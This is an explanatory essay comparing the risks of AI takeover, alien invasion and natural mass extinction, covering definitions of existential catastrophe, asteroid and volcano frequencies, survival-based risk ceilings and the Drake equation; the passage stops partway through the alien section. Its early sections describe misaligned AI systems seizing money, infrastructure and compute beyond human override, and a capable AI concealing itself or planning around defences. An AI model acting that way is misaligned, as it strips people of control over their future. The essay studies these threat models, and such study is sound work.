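# How the risk of AI takeover compares with the risks of alien invasion and mass extinction

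## What is being compared, and what losing control of the future means

Humanity could lose control of its future if a disaster killed everyone, a stronger civilisation arrived from another star, or machines that people built ended up in charge. Researchers in existential risk studies, a small academic field that took shape in the early 2000s, compare such dangers to try to work out which deserve the most worry. Mass extinction, alien invasion and AI takeover are hard to compare because the evidence for each is of a different kind. Evidence about mass extinction comes from rocks and fossils, evidence about alien invasion is mostly the absence of any sign of aliens, and evidence about AI takeover is a mixture of argument and testing.

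About 66 million years ago, an asteroid 10 to 15 km across struck what is now Mexico's Yucatán peninsula. Dust blocked the sunlight, plants stopped growing, and the dinosaurs died out along with most other species. If an asteroid that size hit today, harvests would fail worldwide, and survivors of the blast would depend on stored food and whatever still grew. The field more or less began with *Existential Risks*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002). He thought that an asteroid would have to be more than 1 km across, and probably 3 to 10 km, to cause human extinction.

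In the alien scenario, a technologically superior civilisation reaches Earth, in person or through robot probes, and people cannot stop it from doing what it came to do. It might want the planet or our obedience, or it might care little whether anyone lives here. Bostrom's version is set in the distant future, after humanity has spread between galaxies. Humanity meets a hostile civilisation with much better technology and slowly loses ground to it.

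In the AI scenario, companies and governments first hand more and more decisions to systems that do the work better than people. Some of these systems turn out to be misaligned, meaning their aims differ from those their developers or users intended. By the time anyone notices, the misaligned systems control enough money, infrastructure and computing power that nobody can overrule them. The scenario does not require a machine that hates anyone, which is the central thesis of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026). In Bostrom's example, somebody asks a superintelligent system to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

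### The terms

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a population that can no longer have children is not yet extinct, and that concluding it will become extinct requires further assumptions about biology and technology.

Existential catastrophe is a wider category than human extinction. Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he added that the extinction must be premature and the lost potential must be for desirable development. *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It distinguishes three kinds of future that humanity could not escape: a world without people, a world where civilisation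 has collapsed for good, and a world where civilisation continues in some terrible form.

The difference between these definitions matters for this comparison because AI systems built on Earth are arguably Earth-originating intelligent life. Read literally, Bostrom's wording might not count a takeover in which AI systems killed every human and then built a flourishing civilisation, but it would count one in which aliens did the same. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) deliberately refers only to humanity, covering its extinction or an unrecoverable decline in its potential to thrive. This definition suits the comparison better because it treats AI and aliens alike. An existential catastrophe here therefore means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential while some people survive.

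"Potential" is also ambiguous. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. Potential is roughly the best that could still happen, while expected value is the average over everything that could happen, weighted by probability. Suppose AI systems take over, run things badly for people, and leave them a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever regaining control. The best future is still possible, so on a strict reading humanity has kept its potential, but most of the expected value is gone. Most people would call that a catastrophe, which favours the expected-value definition, though using it requires saying whose probabilities to use.

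A global catastrophe is serious harm on a world scale from which humanity may be able to recover. Bostrom's examples of global but "endurable" disasters include a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, both of which would still be terrible for the people living through them.

In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord said that humanity controls its destiny in a way that chimpanzees do not. Chimpanzees are clever, but they are at the mercy of people. Disempowerment means that people end up in the chimpanzees' position, alive but no longer able to shape what happens to them. AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over the world's decisions and resources against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies.

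### Where the outcomes come apart

A mass extinction is the loss of a large share of species, over 75 per cent by one common standard, in a geologically short time. Humans are one species, so they could survive a mass extinction, and an engineered virus that killed only humans would barely change the number of species. Bostrom classed threats to biodiversity as endurable and left the loss of biodiversity off his list of likely causes of human extinction. An estimate of how often mass extinctions happen therefore can't be used directly as an estimate of how often something would kill everybody.

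Takeover is likewise distinct from killing. Bostrom's paper lists badly programmed superintelligence twice, once among the sudden disasters that end intelligent life and again, as "flawed superintelligence", among the futures in which some advanced civilisation exists but realises only a small part of what was possible. Sienicki and Sienicki go further and allow that people could be permanently disempowered yet materially prosperous. This could happen without an initial disaster if people handed over authority bit by bit until they had no realistic way of taking it back. The two also insist that an argument for extinction needs more support than an argument for disruption. Because people live in scattered places and varied circumstances, anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and plain survival would all fail everywhere.

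The same goes for conquest from space. Conquerors who wanted labour, or were merely indifferent, might leave people alive and powerless.

| Outcome | Everyone dies | Non-human agents rule | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact wipes out most species; human survivors rebuild | No | No | No |
| Impact leaves the survivors as foragers for good | No | No | Yes |
| Impact kills every human | Yes | No | Yes |
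| Aliens subjugate humanity permanently | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems take over and kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems take over; people live well but cannot change course | No | Yes | Depends on the definition |

The outcome in the last row is the hardest to classify. Sienicki and Sienicki count it as an existential endpoint if the loss of influence is permanent, but someone who cares mainly about how well people's lives go might not.

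### What to compare them by

Bostrom assessed a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability. All three threats can affect everyone, so scope does not distinguish them. They differ in probability, time horizon, severity, reversibility, warning time, whether the threat is an agent that can adapt to defences, and how much action can reduce the risk.

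Probability is the hardest to compare, partly because the estimates for each risk are based on such different evidence. Estimates for impacts can use counts of craters and orbits. Estimates about aliens rely on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe is vast and old yet shows no sign of other civilisations. AI takeover has no agreed reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting probability. Humanity's long survival is also less reassuring than it looks, because only survivors can study it (an observation selection effect). Ord told Fitch that establishing a 1 per cent chance by experiment might take a thousand trials and ten bad outcomes. Nobody can run such trials on existential risks, so people have to judge the probabilities from the best available evidence.

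Such a judgement can be reasonable even if the feared event turns out to be impossible. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have. Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because the people deciding could only go by what they knew.

Changing the time horizon alone can change how these risks rank. Ord mostly works with the next hundred years. Bostrom thought we were very unlikely to encounter aliens any time soon, but that a civilisation spread across galaxies could. Over hundreds of millions of years, another large asteroid or comet is close to certain to hit Earth unless somebody deflects it.

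Severity includes both the deaths and the worth of whatever future remains, and people weigh those differently. Expected loss, the probability of an event times the average loss if it happens, is a single number that depends on how they are weighed. Reversibility matters because, as Ord stressed to Fitch, people usually learn to manage a danger by making mistakes and studying what went wrong, and an existential catastrophe leaves no chance to try again.

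The amount of warning a threat gives depends partly on whether it can adapt. An asteroid on a known orbit may give decades of notice, and it cannot react to an attempt to deflect it. Bostrom thought that a nuclear-armed interceptor had a good chance of diverting one if it was detected early. A hostile civilisation or a capable AI system could notice the defence and plan around it, or conceal itself to prevent any warning.

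Bostrom counted a risk as more serious, other things equal, if people can significantly change its probability. He was content to leave alien attack to future generations because he saw nothing anyone could do about it now. A ranking of risks by probability may therefore differ from a ranking by where to direct effort, even for someone who is sure of all the numbers.

### Putting figures on one scale

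Geologists talk about one event in so many million years, and forecasters talk about a chance by 2100. To compare the two, take a disaster with the same probability r in every year, whatever happened in the years before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through a hundred in a row is (1 − r)^100. The chance of at least one disaster in a century is what remains:

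P = 1 − (1 − r)^100

For a rate of one in a million a year, 0.999999^100 is 0.999900005, so P is 0.000099995, or about 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the annual rate by 100 gives almost the same answer, but this shortcut fails for larger rates. At 1 per cent a year, it gives a probability of 100 per cent, while the formula gives 63 per cent.

Bostrom cites an estimate that a body 1 km or more across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, or roughly 1 in 5,000 per century. This is the chance of a collision. The chance of extinction is that number multiplied by the probability that the collision kills everybody, which is presumably small for a body near 1 km across.

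This arithmetic suits state risks, which accumulate for as long as a condition lasts, such as living on a planet that asteroids can hit. Humanity faces a transition risk, or step risk, only once, as it goes through a change. *State vs. step risk*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

A transition has no constant r to put into the formula. The danger is nil before anybody can build systems capable of taking over, it rises while people build them and hand them power, and if all goes well it falls away afterwards. A more natural way to write it is:

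P(catastrophe this century) = P(transition this century) × P(it goes wrong, if it happens)

With made-up figures of 80 per cent and 10 per cent, that comes to 8 per cent. If the period is extended to a thousand years, the one-in-a-million state risk grows about tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, but the transition risk can never exceed 10 per cent. Converting a transition risk over a century into an annual one is just as misleading. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at one in ten over a century, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Precipice*. Spreading that evenly gives about 1 in 950 a year, which is arithmetically correct but assigns the same danger to a year before such systems exist as to the year they arrive.

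The distinction also affects whether to hurry. There is some reason to hurry with a state risk, because every year of exposure adds to the total risk. With a transition, there is no general presumption for or against delay, according to the EA Forum article.

The article also argues that natural risks, which do not arise from human activity, tend to be state risks, while anthropogenic risks, which do, tend to be transition risks. Since anthropogenic risks make up most of the total risk, it concludes that most of the danger lies in transitions. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern poorly, because they arrived once but the danger has lasted as long as the arsenals have, rising and falling with relations between states. The danger from AI could also persist, if people have to keep ever more capable systems under control indefinitely. AI would then carry a yearly risk in addition to the risk from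 the transition itself. Alien invasion is mostly a state risk and, by the definition above, a natural one, even though the invaders would act deliberately.

### From single hazards to ranked lists

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of existential risk studies, treats human extinction as a modern idea. Stories about the end of the world are as old as writing, but somebody survives in nearly all of them. Most naturalists did not accept that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that certain huge bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Fiction writers and essayists then explored the idea of human extinction before scientists did. Lord Byron reportedly worried about comets and mused about using steam power to hurl mountains at them. Beard and Torres trace the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous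 machines to an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler.

After 1945 scientists studied the hazards one at a time. The Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955 warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race through radioactive fallout. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by filling the stratosphere with dust. Their idea helped spur research on nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities has the same effect. Many scientists doubted that mass extinctions were real events until the Yucatán crater was identified in 1990. Scientists did little to rank these hazards against each other. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that this was because nuclear war dominated, so philosophers wrote about "nuclear ethics", and the conversation faded when the Cold War ended.

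Bostrom's 2002 paper lists eleven sudden extinction scenarios in rough order of probability, with badly programmed superintelligence fourth and asteroid or comet impact tenth. Aliens appear on a separate list of slow declines. Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion. He generally ranked human-caused risks above natural ones because humanity had survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, while people had only just started doing things never done on Earth before. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom later edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, is also organized by cause, with sections on risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts.

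Beard and Torres object that sorting risks by cause works only if fairly few causal pathways lead to disaster and each is simple enough to model. Ord has a related worry about treating risks separately. He told Fitch that great-power war might not end humanity by itself, but that ruling it out could remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century, because such a war makes so many other dangers worse.

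## What the record of past extinctions says about natural risks

Bostrom ranked human-caused risks above natural ones on the grounds that humanity has already survived natural hazards for a long time. Other researchers have since used that argument to estimate an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. The limit is fairly firm and fits reasonably well with what geologists and astronomers know about particular hazards, though it covers less than people sometimes assume.

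### The five great extinctions

In 1982 the palaeontologists Jack Sepkoski and David Raup studied the fossil record of marine animals, mostly invertebrates, and found evidence for five mass extinctions in roughly the past 500 million years (Mani 2023). The causes of the more recent extinctions are clearer.

| Extinction | Millions of years ago | Leading explanations |
|---|---|---|
| End-Ordovician | 445 | Rapid glaciation and falling seas; possibly a gamma-ray burst |
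| Late Devonian | 372 | Loss of oxygen in the oceans, for disputed reasons |
| End-Permian | 252 | Flood basalts in Siberia |
| End-Triassic | 201 | Flood basalts around what became the Atlantic |
| End-Cretaceous | 66 | Asteroid impact at Chicxulub in Mexico, perhaps with help from flood basalts in India |

A flood basalt is a series of huge lava flows that can last hundreds of thousands of years, releasing gases that change the climate and the chemistry of the sea. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of what could cause human extinction, lists flood basalts as a significant factor in the last three of the five largest mass extinctions. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs is therefore a poor model for most mass extinctions, which were probably much slower.

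Geologists have argued over what caused the end-Cretaceous extinction because the Deccan Traps eruptions in India happened around the same time as the impact. National Geographic reported on a study that simulated the climate after each event and mapped where dinosaurs could have lived. In the simulations, the eruptions never eliminated the dinosaurs' habitat, and the long-term warming may even have enlarged it. An impact that dimmed sunlight by 15 per cent or more left no habitat anywhere on Earth for any dinosaurs except birds.

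The dinosaurs may also have been unlucky in where the asteroid landed. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, a 2017 study from Tohoku University in Japan, attributes the cooling mainly to soot from burning hydrocarbons in the rocks at the impact site. According to The Conversation, only about 13 per cent of the Earth's surface had suitable rocks, and because the rocks also needed to contain sulphur, the chance of such a disaster was about 1 in 100. These odds assume that soot did most of the damage, which is disputed. The role of sulphur also looks less certain since *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*, a 2025 study, estimated from rock samples that the impact released about 67 billion tonnes of it, a fifth of what earlier models had suggested. If the site did matter that much, most impacts of this size don't cause mass extinctions, and estimating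 the risk from the number of large impacts overstates it.

### How often the hazards strike

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) counts thirteen lesser mass extinctions besides the big five. The total of eighteen in 541 million years is about one every 30 million years. The paper also collects frequencies for individual hazards. Flood basalts occur roughly once every 20 to 30 million years. A supernova or gamma-ray burst close enough to do serious harm, mainly by destroying ozone, occurs perhaps once every 100 to 200 million years, although the 2025 review gives an interval of 250 to 500 million years.

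Estimates for large asteroids come partly from simulation. Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021), in *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, simulated the orbits of 42,721 asteroids more than 5 km across from the belt between Mars and Jupiter over a billion years. They used three copies of each asteroid, with one drifting inward, one drifting outward and one staying put. Asteroids drift because they warm in sunlight and radiate the heat away, and the recoil slowly shifts their orbits. Some copies eventually reached distances where Jupiter's gravity destabilised their orbits and sent them towards the inner planets.

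In the simulation, the copies hit Earth 49 times. Dividing by three gives about 16 impacts per billion years. The rate is about 32 if the asteroids mostly drift towards the unstable zones, which better fits the observed number of large near-Earth asteroids. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a 1994 estimate of one impact over 5 km every 6 million years, which is five to ten times the newer rates. For asteroids over 10 km, the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, the simulation gives two to four impacts per billion years.

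Nesvorný and colleagues left out comets. In Scientific American's *The Shrapnel That Killed the Dinosaurs*, the astronomer Avi Loeb argues that comets from the edge of the solar system sometimes break up near the Sun, and that the fragments raise the rate of giant impacts about tenfold. Loeb thinks asteroids hit too rarely to explain why Chicxulub was so recent. This argument is weak, because even two to four impacts per billion years gives a 12 to 23 per cent chance of at least one in the past 66 million years. Loeb also points to the Chicxulub impactor's carbon-rich composition, but Nesvorný and colleagues found that about half of large impactors should be dark, carbon-rich asteroids. If Loeb is right, impacts by objects over 10 km wide happen about once every 25 to 50 million years.

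Volcanoes are the most uncertain natural risk. An older estimate is that an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happens once every 1.1 million years, while a newer estimate is once every 17,000 years. The 2025 review gives a range of once every 60,000 to 6 million years for eruptions like that of Toba in Indonesia, the most severe of the past two million years.

| Event | Average interval in years | Long-run chance per century |
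|---|---|---|
| Eruption over 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 to 1.1 million | 1 in 170 to 1 in 11,000 |
| Toba-scale eruption | 60,000 to 6 million | 1 in 600 to 1 in 60,000 |
| Flood basalt | 20 to 30 million | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 300,000 |
| Asteroid over 5 km | 30 to 60 million | 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 600,000 |
| Asteroid over 10 km | 250 to 500 million | 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 5 million |
| Nearby stellar explosion | 100 to 500 million | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 5 million |

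The eruption of Toba about 74,000 years ago is the best test of how likely such an event is to kill everyone. Some researchers thought it had nearly wiped people out. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and genetic evidence that most great apes suffered no population crash around that time. People have therefore already survived the frequent hazards in the table, and the hazards that might kill everyone are very rare.

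### What asteroid surveys change

Astronomers now know where most of the big near-Earth asteroids are, so they no longer have to estimate the risk of an impact from the long-run frequency alone. In 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 1 km across. By February 2023, about 95 per cent of an estimated 962 had been catalogued, according to *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues, 2023). None of the catalogued objects threatens Earth in the next hundred years.

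The remaining risk comes from the 5 per cent of asteroids that nobody has found. If they are about as dangerous as the others, the chance of an impact in the coming century is 5 per cent of the long-run 1 in 5,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ord's estimate, quoted in the 2025 review, is similar, at 1 in 120,000. The risk is below the long-run rate because surveys showed that the catalogued asteroids will not hit Earth this century, and no asteroid had to be deflected.

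This reassurance holds for only a few centuries. For a collision, an asteroid's orbit has to pass almost exactly through Earth's, and both bodies have to reach the crossing at the same time. Astronomers can often predict the shape of an orbit for many centuries, but small errors in the asteroid's predicted position along it grow, especially after close passes by a planet. Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues single out the asteroid 1994 PC1, whose orbit will stay within the Moon's distance of Earth's orbit for about 98 per cent of the next thousand years. Astronomers can predict its position until around 2500. After that, they can only estimate the odds of a close pass, unless new observations improve the forecast.

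Surveys of smaller objects are much less complete. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) estimates that they have found about 47 per cent of objects of roughly 140 m and up. In its simulation of five million orbits, three objects hit Earth, which implies about one impact in 11,000 years. One impact more or fewer would have changed that rate by a third. The paper suggests that the known objects arguably no longer add to the risk, since none has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth. Excluding them would lower the chance of an impact in the coming century from about 1 in 110 to about 1 in 210. An impact of this size could destroy a city or a region, but it would not come close to killing everyone.

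Comets are the main large objects missing from catalogues of what could hit Earth. In *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, Salotti (2022) estimates that a long-period comet would give at most about six years' warning, because it spends nearly all its time too far away to see and arrives very fast. A catalogue can't rule out a comet impact this century the way it can for asteroids, so the long-run frequency of comet impacts is still the best guide to the risk.

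### A ceiling from survival

Adding up the known hazards leaves out any hazard that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this by ignoring individual hazards and asking how high the total natural risk could be, given that people are still here. Suppose the chance of extinction is m every year. The chance of surviving T years in a row is (1 − m)^T. If m were large, surviving this long would have taken extraordinary luck. Allowing for luck of up to one in ten means requiring:

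(1 − m)^T ≥ 0.1

Solving for m gives m ≤ 1 − 0.1^(1/T), which is about ln(10) / T, or 2.303 / T, when T is large. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so m is at most 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, which lowers the upper limit to about 1 in 870,000 a year.

The one-in-ten threshold is a choice, and someone more cautious could use one in a million instead. That would replace 2.303 with 13.8 and make the ceiling about six times higher.

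| Track record | Years | Ceiling if luck was up to 1 in 10 | Ceiling if luck was up to 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest widely accepted modern human fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| Moroccan fossils with some older features | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 a year | 1 in 23,000 a year |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 a year | 1 in 43,000 a year |
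| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 145,000 a year |

Over a century, the one-in-ten ceilings come to about 1 in 870 for the species and 1 in 8,700 for the genus. The true risk could be a thousand times lower and humanity would have the same track record, so the ceilings are not estimates of the risk. They also don't mean that the risk has a 90 per cent chance of being below the ceiling, because that chance also depends on how likely each level of risk seemed beforehand.

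The two-million-year figure counts the genus *Homo* as surviving if any one of its species did, although most of them died out during that time. Using the figure to estimate the risk to *Homo sapiens* also assumes that our species faces roughly the same dangers as the whole genus did.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked the ceiling against other records. After a correction for gaps in the fossil record, the median human-like species lasted about 970,000 years, which corresponds to a constant extinction risk of about 1 in 1.4 million a year. Estimates for mammals go as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is above the ceiling from the genus *Homo* but well below the one from *Homo sapiens*. Mass extinctions happen once every 30 million years, a rate far below both ceilings. A badly wrong ceiling would probably have conflicted with at least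 one of these records, though these comparisons don't prove that the ceiling is right.

### The trouble with asking survivors

The observation selection effect could make a dangerous world look safe. If human-like species had evolved on a thousand planets and 999 of them had died out early, members of the remaining species would still see an unbroken record of survival in their own past.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how much this selection effect matters. They assumed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or writing, before anyone could study the past. In their simplest model, this step happens at random, with the same chance each year. Even if the step was extremely improbable, the ceiling on the yearly extinction risk for *Homo sapiens* rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

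Suppose species typically went extinct within 1,000 years but typically took a million years to develop science. Nearly all of them would die out before developing it. The few that did develop it would have done so unusually early, after about 1,000 years, because the slower ones would already be extinct. Their scientists would therefore look back on a much shorter history than ours do.

The argument fails if science always takes a fixed amount of time to develop. If no species could produce scientists in under 195,000 years, any species with scientists would have survived at least that long, however dangerous its world was, and most of our track record would give us no information about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed timetable implausible. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before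 modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is decent evidence that the timetable could vary, though it comes from a single species.

The existential risk researcher Alexey Turchin agrees that survivor bias probably hides only a modest amount of risk, but he worries that it also hides how fragile the world is. Observers may be more likely to find themselves in a world where a catastrophe is overdue and a small human action could set it off. Turchin gives runaway global warming as a possible example. If he is right, the absence of runaway warming in the past would not guarantee that the climate can withstand much disturbance.

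### Using the age of the Earth

Survivor bias is most troublesome for events that would leave nobody to study them. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming or find its traces elsewhere. Even if it happened every 10,000 years in a typical region of space, we would observe that it had never happened here.

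Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, get round this by looking at when Earth formed instead of how long it has survived. Suppose that catastrophes sterilise planets at random, on average once every τ years. The chance that a region of space escapes until time t after the Big Bang is e^(−t/τ). Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, which astronomers can estimate. Observers who have survived should then find that their planets formed at times distributed in proportion to:

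f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

If catastrophes are frequent, τ is small and the second factor shrinks quickly. Nearly all surviving observers would then live on planets that formed early, because planets that formed late had more time to suffer a catastrophe in their region first. Earth formed fairly late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. All observers have survived, but their planets can have formed at very different times, so Earth's formation date provides evidence about the frequency of catastrophes that survival alone does not.

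The calculation rules out an average interval shorter than 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, and one shorter than 1.1 billion years with 99.9 per cent confidence. It does not require knowing how long intelligence takes to evolve, because that time affects early and late planets equally and so cancels out.

The limit applies to events that permanently destroy or sterilise a planet and whose frequency does not depend on human activity. Tegmark and Bostrom's list includes vacuum decay, black holes, strangelets (hypothetical lumps of matter that convert whatever they touch), giant impacts and stellar explosions. It also includes "annihilation by a hostile space-colonizing robot race", so the limit covers some cosmic threats that nobody has observed. But the calculation assumes a roughly constant rate, which suits vacuum decay better than hostile robots, because somebody would have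 to build the robots first.

Many disasters fall outside the limit because they would not sterilise the Earth. The Chicxulub impact killed most species but left others alive. A disease that killed only people would also fall outside the limit, as would an alien conquest that kept the planet habitable. Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude dangers that depend on technology, such as nuclear war and engineered microbes.

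Tegmark and Bostrom make one exception, for particle accelerators, which some people feared might create a black hole or set off vacuum decay. The natural record can limit a human-caused risk when the same kind of event has long occurred in nature, and cosmic rays cause similar collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

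### Fragile systems

The survival ceiling holds only if people today are no easier to kill than their ancestors. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, objects that early humans did not depend on power grids, global trade or a few large food-producing regions. A solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 would not have harmed hunter-gatherers, but it could cause long blackouts now. Flights can carry a natural disease around the world in days. A small asteroid exploding over a tense border might be mistaken for a nuclear attack and provoke a nuclear response.

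Baum also thinks the focus on extinction is too narrow. Civilisation has existed for roughly 10,000 years, and in its present global form for a tiny part of that, so 200,000 years of human survival is little evidence that it can withstand a large eruption. Even moderate asteroid impacts could do great damage. *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions*, a 2025 study, simulated impacts by asteroids roughly 500 to 700 m across. In the worst case, the global average temperature fell by up to 4°C, plant growth on land fell by 36 per cent, and the cold lasted more than four years. Billions of people who rely on a few staple crops could not move somewhere warmer, as a band of foragers might have.

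Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede part of this by limiting their ceiling to risks that have stayed constant or declined. They calculate that for a natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14 under their most cautious ceiling, or 870 under their most optimistic. Most of that risk would then be effectively human-made.

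Baum's objection largely defeats any argument from the survival record that natural hazards can't bring down civilisation. It does less to weaken the upper limit the record puts on extinction risk. People today are far more numerous than their ancestors, have more stored food and scientific knowledge, and live on every continent. To kill everyone, a hazard would also have to kill the people who depend least on fragile modern systems. This argument would be weaker if practically nobody could grow food without modern supplies, a possibility Baum raises.

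### Whether people would survive another Chicxulub

In simulations of a large impact that EarthSky described, soot rose high into the atmosphere, made the first days about as dark as a moonlit night, and prevented photosynthesis for more than a year and a half. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2015) reported a simulation in which the same kind of soot cloud over the modern Earth cut rain and snow to 20 per cent of normal for six years. Without extraordinary preparation, most people would presumably starve after such an impact.

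The planet would probably not freeze over completely. *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth*, a 2024 modelling study, found that a Chicxulub-scale impact froze the whole surface during an ice age, but not in a climate like the one before industrialisation. The study assumed 200 billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide, which contains about 100 billion tonnes of sulphur. That is about 50% more than the newer average estimate from the rocks, so the real cooling from sulphur may have been milder.

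Salotti says that some places would remain safe after the impact of a body 10 km across. He cites earlier work for this rather than analysing it in detail, because his paper is about bodies around 100 km across. One of those could kill everything on the surface and boil the upper 200 m of the oceans. He puts the chance of such an impact at between 3 and 37 per cent over the next billion years, and considers human extinction highly probable, though not certain, if people had only a few years to build shelters.

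Food would be the main problem after a 10 km asteroid impact. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* examined whether rationing, continued trade and foods that need little sunlight could prevent mass starvation in a nuclear winter with 150 million tonnes of soot. Its results don't directly apply to a Chicxulub-scale impact, which would cause deeper darkness. Feeding eight billion people for two dark years may be impossible, but preventing extinction would require feeding far fewer. Feeding a few thousand from stores, and perhaps some fishing afterwards, seems feasible. Some mammals and birds survived the Chicxulub impact without stores or plans. The evidence leans towards some people surviving, but nobody has tested this, and there is little evidence on whether the survivors could rebuild.

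### The present loss of species

Some biologists say that people are causing a sixth mass extinction. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, a 2020 paper, counts about 543 vertebrate species lost since 1900. In its scenario, every species now on the brink would disappear by 2050, bringing the total to 1,058 of 29,400 species, about 117 times the nine expected at the normal rate.

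That total is 3.6 per cent of the species in the study, far below the 75 per cent lost in a mass extinction. The comparison shows how fast species are disappearing, but how many are eventually lost depends on how long this continues. The loss could harm people badly, since farming and fishing depend on other species. *Extinction of the human species* nonetheless finds no direct path in the literature from lost biodiversity to human extinction, although damaged ecosystems could leave people less able to cope with other disasters.

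### Risks with no track record

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-caused extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit that this conclusion relies far more on speculation. One of their examples is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one in a thousand nuclear wars would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, well above their most cautious upper bound on natural risk. But the one in a thousand is an assumption that can't be tested against the fossil record.

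The survival formula is of little use for new technologies because T is so small. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and the same one-in-ten threshold would allow an extinction risk of up to 2.8 per cent a year. For a technology that is ten years old, it would allow about 21 per cent a year. Both figures assume that the risk is the same every year, which does not suit a transition risk such as AI. Unlike particle collisions, AI has never occurred in nature, so the record from before it existed puts no limit on its risk.

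Anyone who accepts the ceiling from the genus *Homo* and thinks AI has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone this century should rank AI above all constant natural extinction risks combined. The record of past extinctions cannot show whether 1 in 1,000 is reasonable, because ten years of survival would give a perfectly safe technology the same 21 per cent ceiling as a deadly one.

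## Estimating the risk of alien invasion without having observed aliens

Alien invasion has no track record either, apart from the fact that nobody seems to have conquered Earth in its 4.5 billion years. Anyone who wants a probability has to build it out of parts. For aliens to invade in a given period, another civilisation has to exist, be able to reach or affect Earth, learn that we are here, be hostile or indifferent to us, and arrive within that period:

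P(invasion) = P(exists) × P(can reach us) × P(learns of us) × P(hostile or indifferent) × P(arrives in the period)

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, because the conditions are connected. A civilisation that can cross the galaxy can presumably also detect a planet with life, and one that settles every planet it reaches doesn't need to know about us.

### Whether anyone is out there

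The usual starting point is the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised to estimate N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. fl is the fraction of habitable planets where life begins, fi is the fraction of those where intelligence evolves, and fc is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

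Astronomers know the first few factors in the Drake equation fairly well, but nobody knows how often life begins. Published estimates of N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, run from 0.0003 to 100 million. The high estimates lead to the Fermi paradox. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) puts the time a civilisation would need to spread through the galaxy at 1 to 100 million years. The galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old, so if the high estimates were right, at least one civilisation should have reached Earth by now.

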